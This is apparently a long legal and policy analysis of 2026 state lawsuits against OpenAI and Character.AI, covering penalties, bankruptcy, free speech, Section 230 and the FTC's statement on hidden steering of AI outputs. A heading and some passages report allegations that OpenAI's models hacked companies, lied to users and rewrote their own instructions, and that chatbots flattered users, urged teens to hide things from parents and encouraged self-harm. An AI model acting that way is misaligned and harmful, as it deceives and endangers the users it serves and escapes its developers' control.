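| Control of models | OpenAI's models hacked other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions |

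The lawsuits share claims of deception. *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (Schulz, 2026) reports that West Virginia alleges OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT puts safety first. Arizona's allegation about secrecy is more specific and would be easier to test. Investigators could pose as troubled teenagers, ask ChatGPT whether to tell their parents, and count how often it advised them not to.

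The claims about hacking fit consumer protection law less well. Idaho wrote that OpenAI's behavior had created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A judge applying a test like the FTC's injury test would want to know how likely such a collapse is. The break-in at Hugging Face did happen, but the states still have to connect it to consumers in Idaho or Kansas.

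The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Experts don't agree on how to demonstrate alignment, so a judge couldn't tell whether OpenAI had complied with an order in those words. The order that failed in the LabMD case had the same defect. An order to verify ages, or to alert a linked parent when a child mentions suicide, would be far easier to enforce.

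Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, that the states sued separately so that each could use its own statute. Nebraska's attorney general said he wanted a jury of Nebraskans to decide how ChatGPT had harmed people there. Separate suits are also hard to move to federal court, because a state doesn't count as a "citizen" under the rule that lets federal judges hear disputes between citizens of different states. OpenAI may therefore have to defend the same advertisements before nine state judges, including Florida's, and could win in some states and lose in others.

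Private lawyers are working on some of these cases. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, asked in a letter for approval to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for the OpenAI investigation and any lawsuit that followed. The firm would work for a contingent fee, usually a share of whatever the state recovers. Lawyers from another firm, Keller Postman, signed Florida's complaint. Contingent fees let a small state sue a company with far more money, but they also give the state's lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment over changes that would make the chatbot safer.

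### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It mentioned parental controls and break reminders. The company also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

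OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT has changed. The company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections on suicide and sexual content, and Fortune reported that all of the states' allegations may concern earlier versions. This argument would help OpenAI more against a court order than against penalties. A judge may see no reason to order a safeguard that OpenAI already has, but a company can still owe money for past violations.

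The states reply that the new version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a group that rates products for children, said in October that some of the teen protections don't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they do. The phrase "industry-leading" is also a new safety claim, and if OpenAI uses it in marketing, the states can ask which rival products it tested and how.

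Bird quoted Altman as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI and for people's freedom to use it, and said that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. But the unfairness test allows some harm when the benefits outweigh it, so the remark isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The states need to show that OpenAI could have prevented these particular harms without giving up much of the benefit.

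By early December, none of the nine states had announced a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. The company will raise free speech and immunity defenses, which could end some of the claims before trial.

### Kentucky and Utah

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, a company that let users talk to invented characters. The state alleged that the company presented its chatbots as harmless entertainment while they exposed children to sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm. Character.AI had stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations two months earlier, so the case was largely about conduct before that change.

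Kentucky also made claims about children's personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. Florida's count about children under 13 is similar. These claims can be easier to prove than claims about self-harm, because the state only has to show that the company collected a child's data without proper consent, not that a conversation caused an injury.

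Utah's June 2025 lawsuit against Snap mainly concerns Snapchat features that allegedly keep teenagers hooked, but it also covers My AI, the app's chatbot. Utah alleges that Snap released My AI to young users without adequate testing, and that the chatbot advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. The user was actually an adult testing the chatbot, so the conversation is evidence of what My AI would tell a teenager but doesn't show that a teenager was harmed.

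Snap built My AI with models from other developers, including OpenAI. If Utah wins, a company that adds someone else's model to its app will struggle to blame that model's developer for what the chatbot tells children.

### What counts as one violation

Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The next table assumes that ChatGPT has 3 million weekly users in Florida, that each has five conversations a week, and that 20,000 users are under 13. The complaint mentions only "millions" of users and "tens of thousands" under 13. For dangerous conversations, the table uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and assumes that 1 in 1,000 of those users gets a dangerous reply each week.

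| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement or web page | 20 | $200,000 |
| Each dangerous conversation in a year | 234 | $2.34 million |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each weekly user | 3 million | $30 billion |
| Every conversation in a year | 780 million | $7.8 trillion |

The largest figure is about nine times OpenAI's value, which Florida's complaint puts at $850 billion, and it includes harmless requests, such as those for recipes. Judges are unlikely to accept it. The Constitution also bars fines grossly out of proportion to the offense.

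Counting dangerous conversations produces one of the smallest penalty totals, even though those conversations do the worst harm. A state can ask for thousands of times as much by counting everyone who saw a misleading advertisement. Attorneys general therefore have a financial reason to focus on OpenAI's statements, even when they care more about how ChatGPT behaves.

Violations can number in the hundreds of thousands when a court counts marketing materials individually. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual communications, such as brochures, as violations and imposed $1,250 for each. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million of the penalty, or about 240,000 violations. An AI developer has more precise records than a maker of medical implants, because its servers can log how many people in Florida opened a page for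 parents.

Iowa's higher limit may not lead to larger total penalties. Under its statute, a course of conduct doesn't become several violations merely because the company repeats it to more than one person. If OpenAI showed one misleading advertisement to a million Iowans, it could argue that it owes at most $40,000. If it showed the same advertisement to a million people in Florida, that state could argue for $10,000 per viewer, or $10 billion. Iowa would have to find many different misleading claims or practices to reach even $10 million.

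### What states have won from Meta

The states are confident partly because of their success against Meta. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury in a case about child safety on Meta's platforms found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection statute and imposed $375 million in penalties. The state's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have found at least 75,000 violations.

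In August, a much larger settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to add stronger safety measures for children. Fortune puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a blog post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World that collects the complaints, gives $16.7 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credits the states' consumer protection strategy with winning $942 million from Meta, a figure that may cover court awards but not the settlement.

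The New Mexico verdict is a better guide than the settlement to what a chatbot company might face, because jurors heard evidence and decided that Meta had broken the law. The settlement shows only what Meta would pay to avoid further trials, and it does not bind other companies.

There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI will lose as Meta did. States investigated Meta for years and obtained the company's own research on how its products affected teenagers. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies largely on public sources. The 42-state subpoena may produce comparable documents, but the states haven't shown that they have any yet.

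The products also differ. Meta exposed huge numbers of teenagers to features such as endless scrolling and notifications, so an expert could study their effects on a whole population. ChatGPT gives every user different answers, and the most serious harms are rare. The states' claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable most resembles the Meta cases, because a general tendency to flatter affects every user. OpenAI would have records of how the overly flattering update it withdrew in 2025 changed people's use of ChatGPT.

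In another respect, a chatbot company is in a weaker position than Meta. Meta could say that other users had written many of the messages that hurt children, whereas OpenAI's own product generated the replies in the states' complaints.

The coalition suing OpenAI is also much smaller, with nine attorneys general compared with the 42 who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. All nine except Arizona's are Republicans. The other states may be waiting for the results of their joint investigation.

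### Suits by consumers and families

Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted about 80 injury suits and state suits against OpenAI by mid-October. Most states let consumers sue under their consumer protection statutes, but limits on these suits often make the statutes a poor fit for a death or an injury. Florida excludes claims for both. Arkansas requires private plaintiffs to prove an actual financial loss from relying on the unlawful practice, and it bars most class actions. Iowa allows private class actions only with the attorney general's approval.

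A private plaintiff suing under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and can win only the return of what the company took and a court order. Adam Raine's parents included such a claim in their suit against OpenAI. A year's subscription at $20 a month costs $240, so the family's negligence and product liability claims are worth far more. But the consumer claim could lead to an order changing how ChatGPT responds to other teenagers.

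Consumer protection laws work better for people who paid for a product that didn't do what the company promised. Suppose 500,000 parents each paid $240 for a chatbot because its developer falsely advertised it as safe for teenagers. If they could sue together and recover the full price, the developer would owe $120 million, even if no child was harmed. Its lawyers would argue that the families got most of what they paid for, so a court might award only the difference between the price and what the chatbot was worth.

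Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, brought an early private lawsuit against the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go forward, including a claim under the statute Florida is now using against OpenAI. Garcia and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had deceived anyone.

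### When the company can't pay

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

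Kentucky's statute allows penalties of up to $2,000 per willful violation in most cases. At that rate, 16,000 violations would use up the $32 million, and Character.AI had millions of users.

Kentucky would probably collect much less than that. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but a state can usually continue a consumer protection case and win a judgment. It then has to seek payment through the bankruptcy court. If the company is liquidated under Chapter 7, penalties that don't compensate anyone are paid only after ordinary creditors' claims.

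Suppose $27 million of the sale price is left after paying legal fees and secured loans, injured families are owed $100 million, and a state has won a $50 million penalty. The families would get 27 cents on the dollar and the state would get nothing. If the state had an equal claim, it would take $9 million that would otherwise go to the families. The rule makes penalties less of a threat to a failing company, but it leaves more money for the people the company hurt.

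Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that OpenAI's lawyers should be considering bankruptcy, because of the number of suits against the company and predictions that it will run short of money. But a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars can sell shares to pay even a very large settlement. Bankruptcy is a greater risk for small companies that sell companion chatbots, which may have few assets by the time a state wins its case.

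A state can still influence what happens to a bankrupt company's product and data. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Since 2005, federal law has restricted bankrupt companies from selling personal data in ways their privacy policies forbid, a problem the Toysmart case exposed in 2000. Character.AI now says the buyer will receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

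The company also says the service will keep running. Its buyer may not have to pay for past violations, because bankruptcy courts often let buyers take a business free of earlier claims. But a state can sue the new owner if the chatbots keep encouraging users to harm themselves after the sale.

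## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption

Even if a state proves that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, the developer can argue that the Constitution or a federal law blocks the case. The First Amendment may protect what a model writes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. The Trump administration also argues that the FTC Act preempts some state AI laws. The free speech and Section 230 defenses are much stronger in a case about a chatbot's answers than in one about the company's own advertising.

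### Safety claims as advertising

Under the Supreme Court's decision in Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission (1980), the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A developer that advertises a 99% refusal rate without evidence therefore can't defend the claim as free speech. Even critics who think the FTC is overreaching on AI, such as ICLE, accept that the agency can bring careful cases over false marketing without intruding on protected expression.

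A developer may argue that its statements about safety weren't advertising. Executives write essays and testify about AI risk, and much of what they say is political debate. Nike made a similar argument after it publicly defended working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the statements were commercial speech.

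Under the California court's reasoning, "we test every model before release" could be a commercial claim even in an essay about AI policy, but a prediction that AI will do more good than harm would not be one. Courts in other states don't have to follow that ruling.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. Since Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), courts have let the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising. A warning that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations would probably qualify if the developer's own tests show that they do.

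Disclosure requirements are harder to defend against free speech challenges when they cover contested subjects. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. A developer might use that decision to challenge SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. But testing whether a model can help build a weapon is a more factual matter than defining hate speech.

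### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights. But according to a news report from MTSU's Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

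Conway also let product liability claims go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On that approach, a state can sue a developer for failing to verify ages without asking a judge to penalize the ideas the app expresses.

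On its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE criticizes Conway's First Amendment analysis as cursory. The criticism is fair, since she gave no final answer. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed her ruling. The ruling shows that a chatbot company can lose an early free speech argument, but a later judge could easily disagree.

Developers have good arguments for First Amendment protection. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. In comments to the FTC, ACLU (2026) compares these choices with the editorial decisions it believes OpenAI makes in the Model Spec, the company's published instructions for its models. For example, OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to avoid gore and to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable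 sources. ICLE compares chatbots with search engines and cites a 2014 ruling that protected the Chinese search engine Baidu when activists accused it of censoring pro-democracy results in New York.

But a developer doesn't choose each answer the way an editor chooses an article. In her concurrence in Moody, Justice Barrett left open whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands content decisions to a language model. A developer such as OpenAI would also have trouble claiming that a dangerous answer expressed its editorial judgment while arguing, as developers usually do, that nobody there intended or foresaw it.

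Users may have First Amendment rights of their own, whether or not the chatbot does. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, relies partly on Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), which struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. A concurring justice noted that the foreign governments sending it might have had no rights, but the people receiving it did. Dobson Santiago would still let the government regulate how a company builds a chatbot, but admits that design and speech are often inseparable. For example, the defect in a companion chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention lies in what it says to him, unlike the defect in a lawnmower without a blade guard.

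If courts decide that chatbot output is fully protected speech, most injury lawsuits could fail. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that plaintiffs might have to meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement, which requires speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A false assurance that two medicines are safe together would not meet that test.

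Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991) shows how courts might treat such an answer. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability law doesn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

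A developer would compare a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines to the mushroom guide. A state would compare it to a faulty chart, especially if the company had promoted the chatbot for making health decisions. The state could add that Putnam neither wrote nor edited its book, whereas the developer built the system that composed the answer.

### Rulings since Garcia

In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI, treating ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's. The court applied the constitutional rule that a public figure must prove the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. That rule gives developers considerable protection, but in applying it the court assumed that a chatbot's answer can defame someone.

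The ACLU cites rulings from California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026 that protected political content made with AI. The rulings only weakly support a developer's own defense, because people made and published that content, using AI as a tool.

The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in Chiles v. Salazar may matter more. Colorado had restricted what licensed counselors could say to clients in talk therapy. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, former FTC policy director Sayyed (2026) writes that the Court held that the law regulated speech based on viewpoint and required more rigorous review. After Chiles, a state will find it harder to argue that advice loses protection because it comes in a private conversation, as a chatbot's does. But Sayyed points out that the Court also listed fraud among the traditional exceptions to free speech protection.

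A federal court may soon have to answer the question Conway left open. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting has asked a judge to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

In an FTC case, the First Amendment question would matter most for an unfairness claim. ICLE argues that an unfairness case over inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury. It cites United States v. Alvarez (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors. The argument is persuasive if the complaint is that a chatbot gave a slanted account of history, but weaker if its answer led users to take a fatal dose, because the injury is then a death. A judge might still ask whether the FTC could prevent that death without controlling what the chatbot says,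 for example by requiring age checks or a clear warning.

### The complaint about Snap's chatbot

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about free speech and chatbots in January 2025. Four days before President Trump took office, the agency announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Department of Justice. The complaint alleged that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posed risks and caused harm to young users.

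Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, writing that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) writes that neither agency had published the complaint by July 2026. Moriarty, who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, points to lawsuits by Utah, Texas and Arkansas that accuse Snap of falsely calling My AI safe. He finds it hard to reconcile Ferguson's dissent with the FTC's aggressive view of deception in 2026.

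Whether there is an inconsistency depends on what the FTC alleged. If it accused Snap of lying about My AI's safety, Ferguson's constitutional objection was weak, since the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. If it argued that My AI's replies were unfair in themselves, he raised a serious question that courts haven't settled. Moriarty acknowledges that nobody outside the government can tell which it alleged.

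### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a Facebook user posts false medical advice, an injured reader generally can't sue Facebook for publishing it. The law has no general exception for civil cases brought by the FTC or state attorneys general.

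Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. OpenAI's software generates every word of a ChatGPT reply, so OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for it. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch said that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and isn't protected, but a remark in oral argument isn't a ruling.

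A developer could answer that the user wrote the prompt and that other people wrote the training text. Courts usually test such arguments by asking who contributed the unlawful part. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit held a housing website responsible for questions that made users state their sex and whether they had children, but not for what users wrote in an open comment box.

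If someone pastes a libelous paragraph into a chatbot and asks it to fix the spelling, the developer has a good claim to immunity because the user supplied the libel. The claim is weaker if a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the chatbot wrongly answers yes, because the model generated the dangerous content.

The FTC has defeated a Section 230 defense in an unfairness case. Accusearch ran a website that sold people's confidential phone records. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the company was partly responsible for the content because it had paid outside researchers to obtain the records. A developer whose model generates the answer is more directly involved in creating the content than Accusearch was.

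Some uses of AI fall in between. If a chatbot accurately quotes a false article from another website, its developer looks more like a search engine operator. A company such as Snap, which built My AI with other developers' models, might argue that those developers were the "other" content provider. That argument would be weaker if Snap wrote the instructions that shaped My AI's replies.

Section 230 usually doesn't protect a company from claims that it broke its own promises. Families sued Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, after a teenager who had been bullied on it died by suicide. They said Yolo had broken its promise to users that it would ban harassers and reveal their identities. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit allowed their misrepresentation claims to proceed because Yolo had made the promise itself, but it dismissed their claims that the app's design was defective.

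Companies sometimes win lawsuits over promises they made. In Murphy v. Twitter (2021), a California appeals court rejected claims based on Twitter's statements about its rules because the plaintiff was in substance challenging its decision to ban her account. A chatbot developer would have trouble using that decision to defend a false statement about how often its chatbot refuses requests, because such a statement concerns the performance of the developer's own product.

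The next table gives the likely strength of both defenses against different claims.

| Claim against a developer | First Amendment defense | Section 230 defense |
|---|---|---|
| It advertised a false refusal rate | Weak | Weak |
| It broke a public promise to test each model | Weak if the promise was commercial speech | Weak |
| It didn't verify users' ages | Moderate | Weak if the developer's own model wrote the harmful replies |
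| Its chatbot gave a fatal answer about medicines | Uncertain, possibly strong | Weak |
| Its chatbot accurately quoted a false web page | Strong in many cases | Stronger |

The age verification entry reflects Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. States can cite that decision, but age checks are harder to defend for a general chatbot because most of what it writes is lawful for children to read.

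### What the White House told the FTC to do

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 required a review of past FTC orders, which led the FTC to set aside its order against Rytr. Under the plan, the agency also had to check that investigations opened under President Biden didn't rest on legal theories that would hold back AI too much. A White House plan can't change what Section 5 prohibits, though it can affect which cases the FTC brings. The FTC finalized its order against Workado a month after the plan was released.

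The administration then turned to state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove from a bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations, and an attempt to add the moratorium to a defense bill also failed. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. According to Moriarty, the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the administration to draft legislation that would override them.

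The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration looked for a conflict with a law Congress had already passed. The FTC missed the March deadline and published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

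### How the FTC connects hidden steering to deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) first argues that AI companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answers that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes marketing phrases such as "Like an expert in your pocket".

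The agency then argues that people believe these representations. It cites a figure that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. It concludes from this that consumers have no reason to suspect a system of pursuing a hidden ideological goal.

The FTC says a company that steers its model toward such a goal without telling users is likely to deceive them. The company's motive doesn't matter, so obeying a state law is no excuse. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC excludes "hallucinations" because they come from technical limits, not a design decision.

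The FTC argues that Section 5 preempts any state law that requires a company to deceive customers, because the two conflict. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote in May 2026. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC is concerned that the law could lead companies to alter outputs because it makes them potentially liable when customers use AI in ways that discriminate.

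The statement isn't law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement normally "the least binding form of guidance" an agency issues. The public comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and no public sign of a final version had appeared by early December.

### Whether safety training could count as deception

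Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective "in the same formal sense" as an undisclosed political goal does. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a realistic poisoning scene, and the chatbot keeps the method vague because its developer trained it to do so to prevent poisonings.

The FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. It also accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. But a fictional poisoning scene is generally protected speech, so these exceptions may not cover the novelist's case. Sayyed finds no basis in deception law for exempting safety measures while condemning "equity".

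The FTC could justify the distinction with evidence of what users expect. Most users probably expect a mainstream chatbot to refuse to help a poisoner, and far fewer may expect it to slant answers about history. A survey could test both assumptions, but the FTC hasn't cited one.

How the developer limits the answer also matters. If the chatbot openly refuses, the novelist knows that something other than the request shaped the reply. The riskiest practice would be to train a model to give subtly false answers to dangerous questions, such as a laboratory procedure with deliberate mistakes. This might stop a terrorist, but it would also mislead a legitimate scientist, and the developer's good motive would be no defense.

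A developer could answer the FTC's theory by disclosing the chatbot's limits where users will notice. It could tell people at sign-up that the chatbot refuses some lawful requests, or gives shorter answers to them, for safety reasons, and it could have the chatbot tell them whenever it withholds something. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because the FTC wants disclosures to be more prominent the more they contradict what users expect.

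In joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) suggest more technical disclosures, such as test results or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. These disclosures would be useful but incomplete, because developers train much of a model's safety behavior into its parameters, where users cannot read it.

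The FTC's theory could also help people who want safer chatbots. If users expect a chatbot to serve their objectives, a developer that secretly trains one to flatter them and keep them talking may be deceiving them. Moriarty similarly suggests that users might reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests, not those of paying advertisers. States that accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT too agreeable could use this reasoning.

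### The objections and the FTC's best case

Many of the objections concern evidence. Sayyed says the 90% figure shows that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about how companies train it. He considers many of the marketing phrases puffery and would have the FTC examine each company's claims separately. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic advertises Claude as safe as well as accurate. The FTC can't easily derive one industry-wide expectation from such different promises.

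The three groups also argue that no neutral version of a model exists. Developers have to train a raw model further before it can hold a useful conversation, and they decide which answers to reward. A model can get a date wrong, but a request for marriage advice has no single accurate answer. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

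The constitutional objection is more serious. The joint comments give the hypothetical example of an agency telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its coverage or print a prominent disclaimer. They warn that a future Commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. The ACLU argues that the FTC's open-ended disclosure standard would let the agency police editorial decisions, and notes that the Supreme Court in Moody rejected government efforts to balance private speech.

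Groups that favor light regulation share this concern. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state laws is a problem, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, mostly in the states. But it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. ICLE cites Google as an example of the market correcting a biased chatbot, since Google revised its AI product in 2024 after the public criticized its ideologically charged false outputs. But users could see those outputs, unlike hidden steering.

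The FTC's case is also strongest against hidden steering. Suppose a company advertises an impartial assistant for choosing medicines but secretly instructs it to favor one manufacturer. No single answer would reveal the bias, so users couldn't protect themselves by comparing answers or checking a few facts. The FTC could prove the deception by comparing the advertisement with the company's instructions, without deciding which medicine is best. It could use the same method against a company that promised political neutrality but secretly trained its model to favor a party.

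FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), comments from a national security think tank, supports the general concern, arguing that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Moriarty, though a critic, reads the FTC's legal analysis as covering what companies claim about their models, not what the models themselves say. On that reading, a company may build a chatbot with any politics as long as it doesn't misrepresent them to customers.

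The FTC weakens this case by finding an implied promise of neutrality in almost every AI product. In International Harvester, the Commission refused to treat pure silence as deceptive because the theory would have had almost no limit. Moriarty thinks the 2026 theory has a similar problem. The agency's examples also concern progressive goals such as correcting "historical injustices", which helps developers argue that the government is punishing a viewpoint. A final statement limited to specific promises and hidden instructions that contradict them would be much easier to defend.

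### Whether state laws must give way

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law in several ways. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. Federal law also preempts a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The FTC admits that the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, and ICLE says no court has held that the Act occupies the whole field of consumer protection. State consumer protection statutes have operated alongside the Act for decades. The FTC therefore has to show that a state law conflicts with the Act.

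The FTC's own remedy, disclosure, makes it difficult for the agency to show that state and federal law conflict. If a state law leads a developer to adjust a hiring tool so that it doesn't discriminate, the developer can make the adjustment and tell customers about it. It has then obeyed the state law and, by the FTC's account, avoided deceiving anyone. Sayyed, the ACLU and ICLE all conclude that the FTC hasn't identified a real conflict.

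The ACLU adds that discrimination in hiring or housing is conduct, not speech, and that reasonable consumers may well expect AI systems to obey civil rights law. If consumers do expect this, the FTC's claim that such laws require deception would fail.

The argument that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of Section 5 is no stronger. Moriarty notes that Ferguson, when he was Virginia's solicitor general, called this kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine". In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court gave little weight to a federal agency's view that its rules preempted state law, partly because the agency hadn't asked for public comment on that view. The FTC did ask for comments, but a court would still decide for itself whether Section 5 preempts Colorado's law.

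The state suits against OpenAI are even less likely to conflict with Section 5 because they rely mostly on statutes that ban deception and unfairness, as the FTC Act does. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is also easy to reconcile with a federal ban on misleading consumers. A new act of Congress would threaten these cases much more than the FTC's statement does. Executive Order 14365 says that the administration's proposed legislation shouldn't override otherwise lawful state child safety laws, but Congress could write a broader or narrower law.

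### Who controls the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to change slowly. It has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and commissioners serve seven-year terms. The FTC Act allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935).

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming they had done anything wrong. Slaughter sued. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered her case, Trump v. Slaughter. That December it heard arguments on whether Congress can restrict the president's power to remove commissioners. The removals affected the FTC's work while the case was pending. Moriarty wrote in July 2026 that the agency no longer had any minority-party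 commissioners.

A president who can fire commissioners at will can expect them to follow instructions. The FTC wrote its policy statement because an executive order required it. FTC (2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that the comments would help the agency form a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. An independent Commission might have reached the same conclusion about hidden steering, but it would have been freer to tell the White House that the preemption argument was weak.

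The public also loses the debate between commissioners. Ferguson's dissents, for example, explained his objections to the Rytr and Snap cases. Without members of the other party, the Commission is unlikely to have anyone who will publicly explain why it dropped a case against a developer, or whether it treated a company with connections to the White House differently.

Presidential control of the FTC makes enforcement harder to predict, but doesn't always make it weak. The same Commission that set aside Rytr's order demanded safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic ten months later. A developer that relaxes its safety claims because the current FTC seems uninterested could face new commissioners in 2029, and the agency generally has five years to seek penalties when the law allows them.

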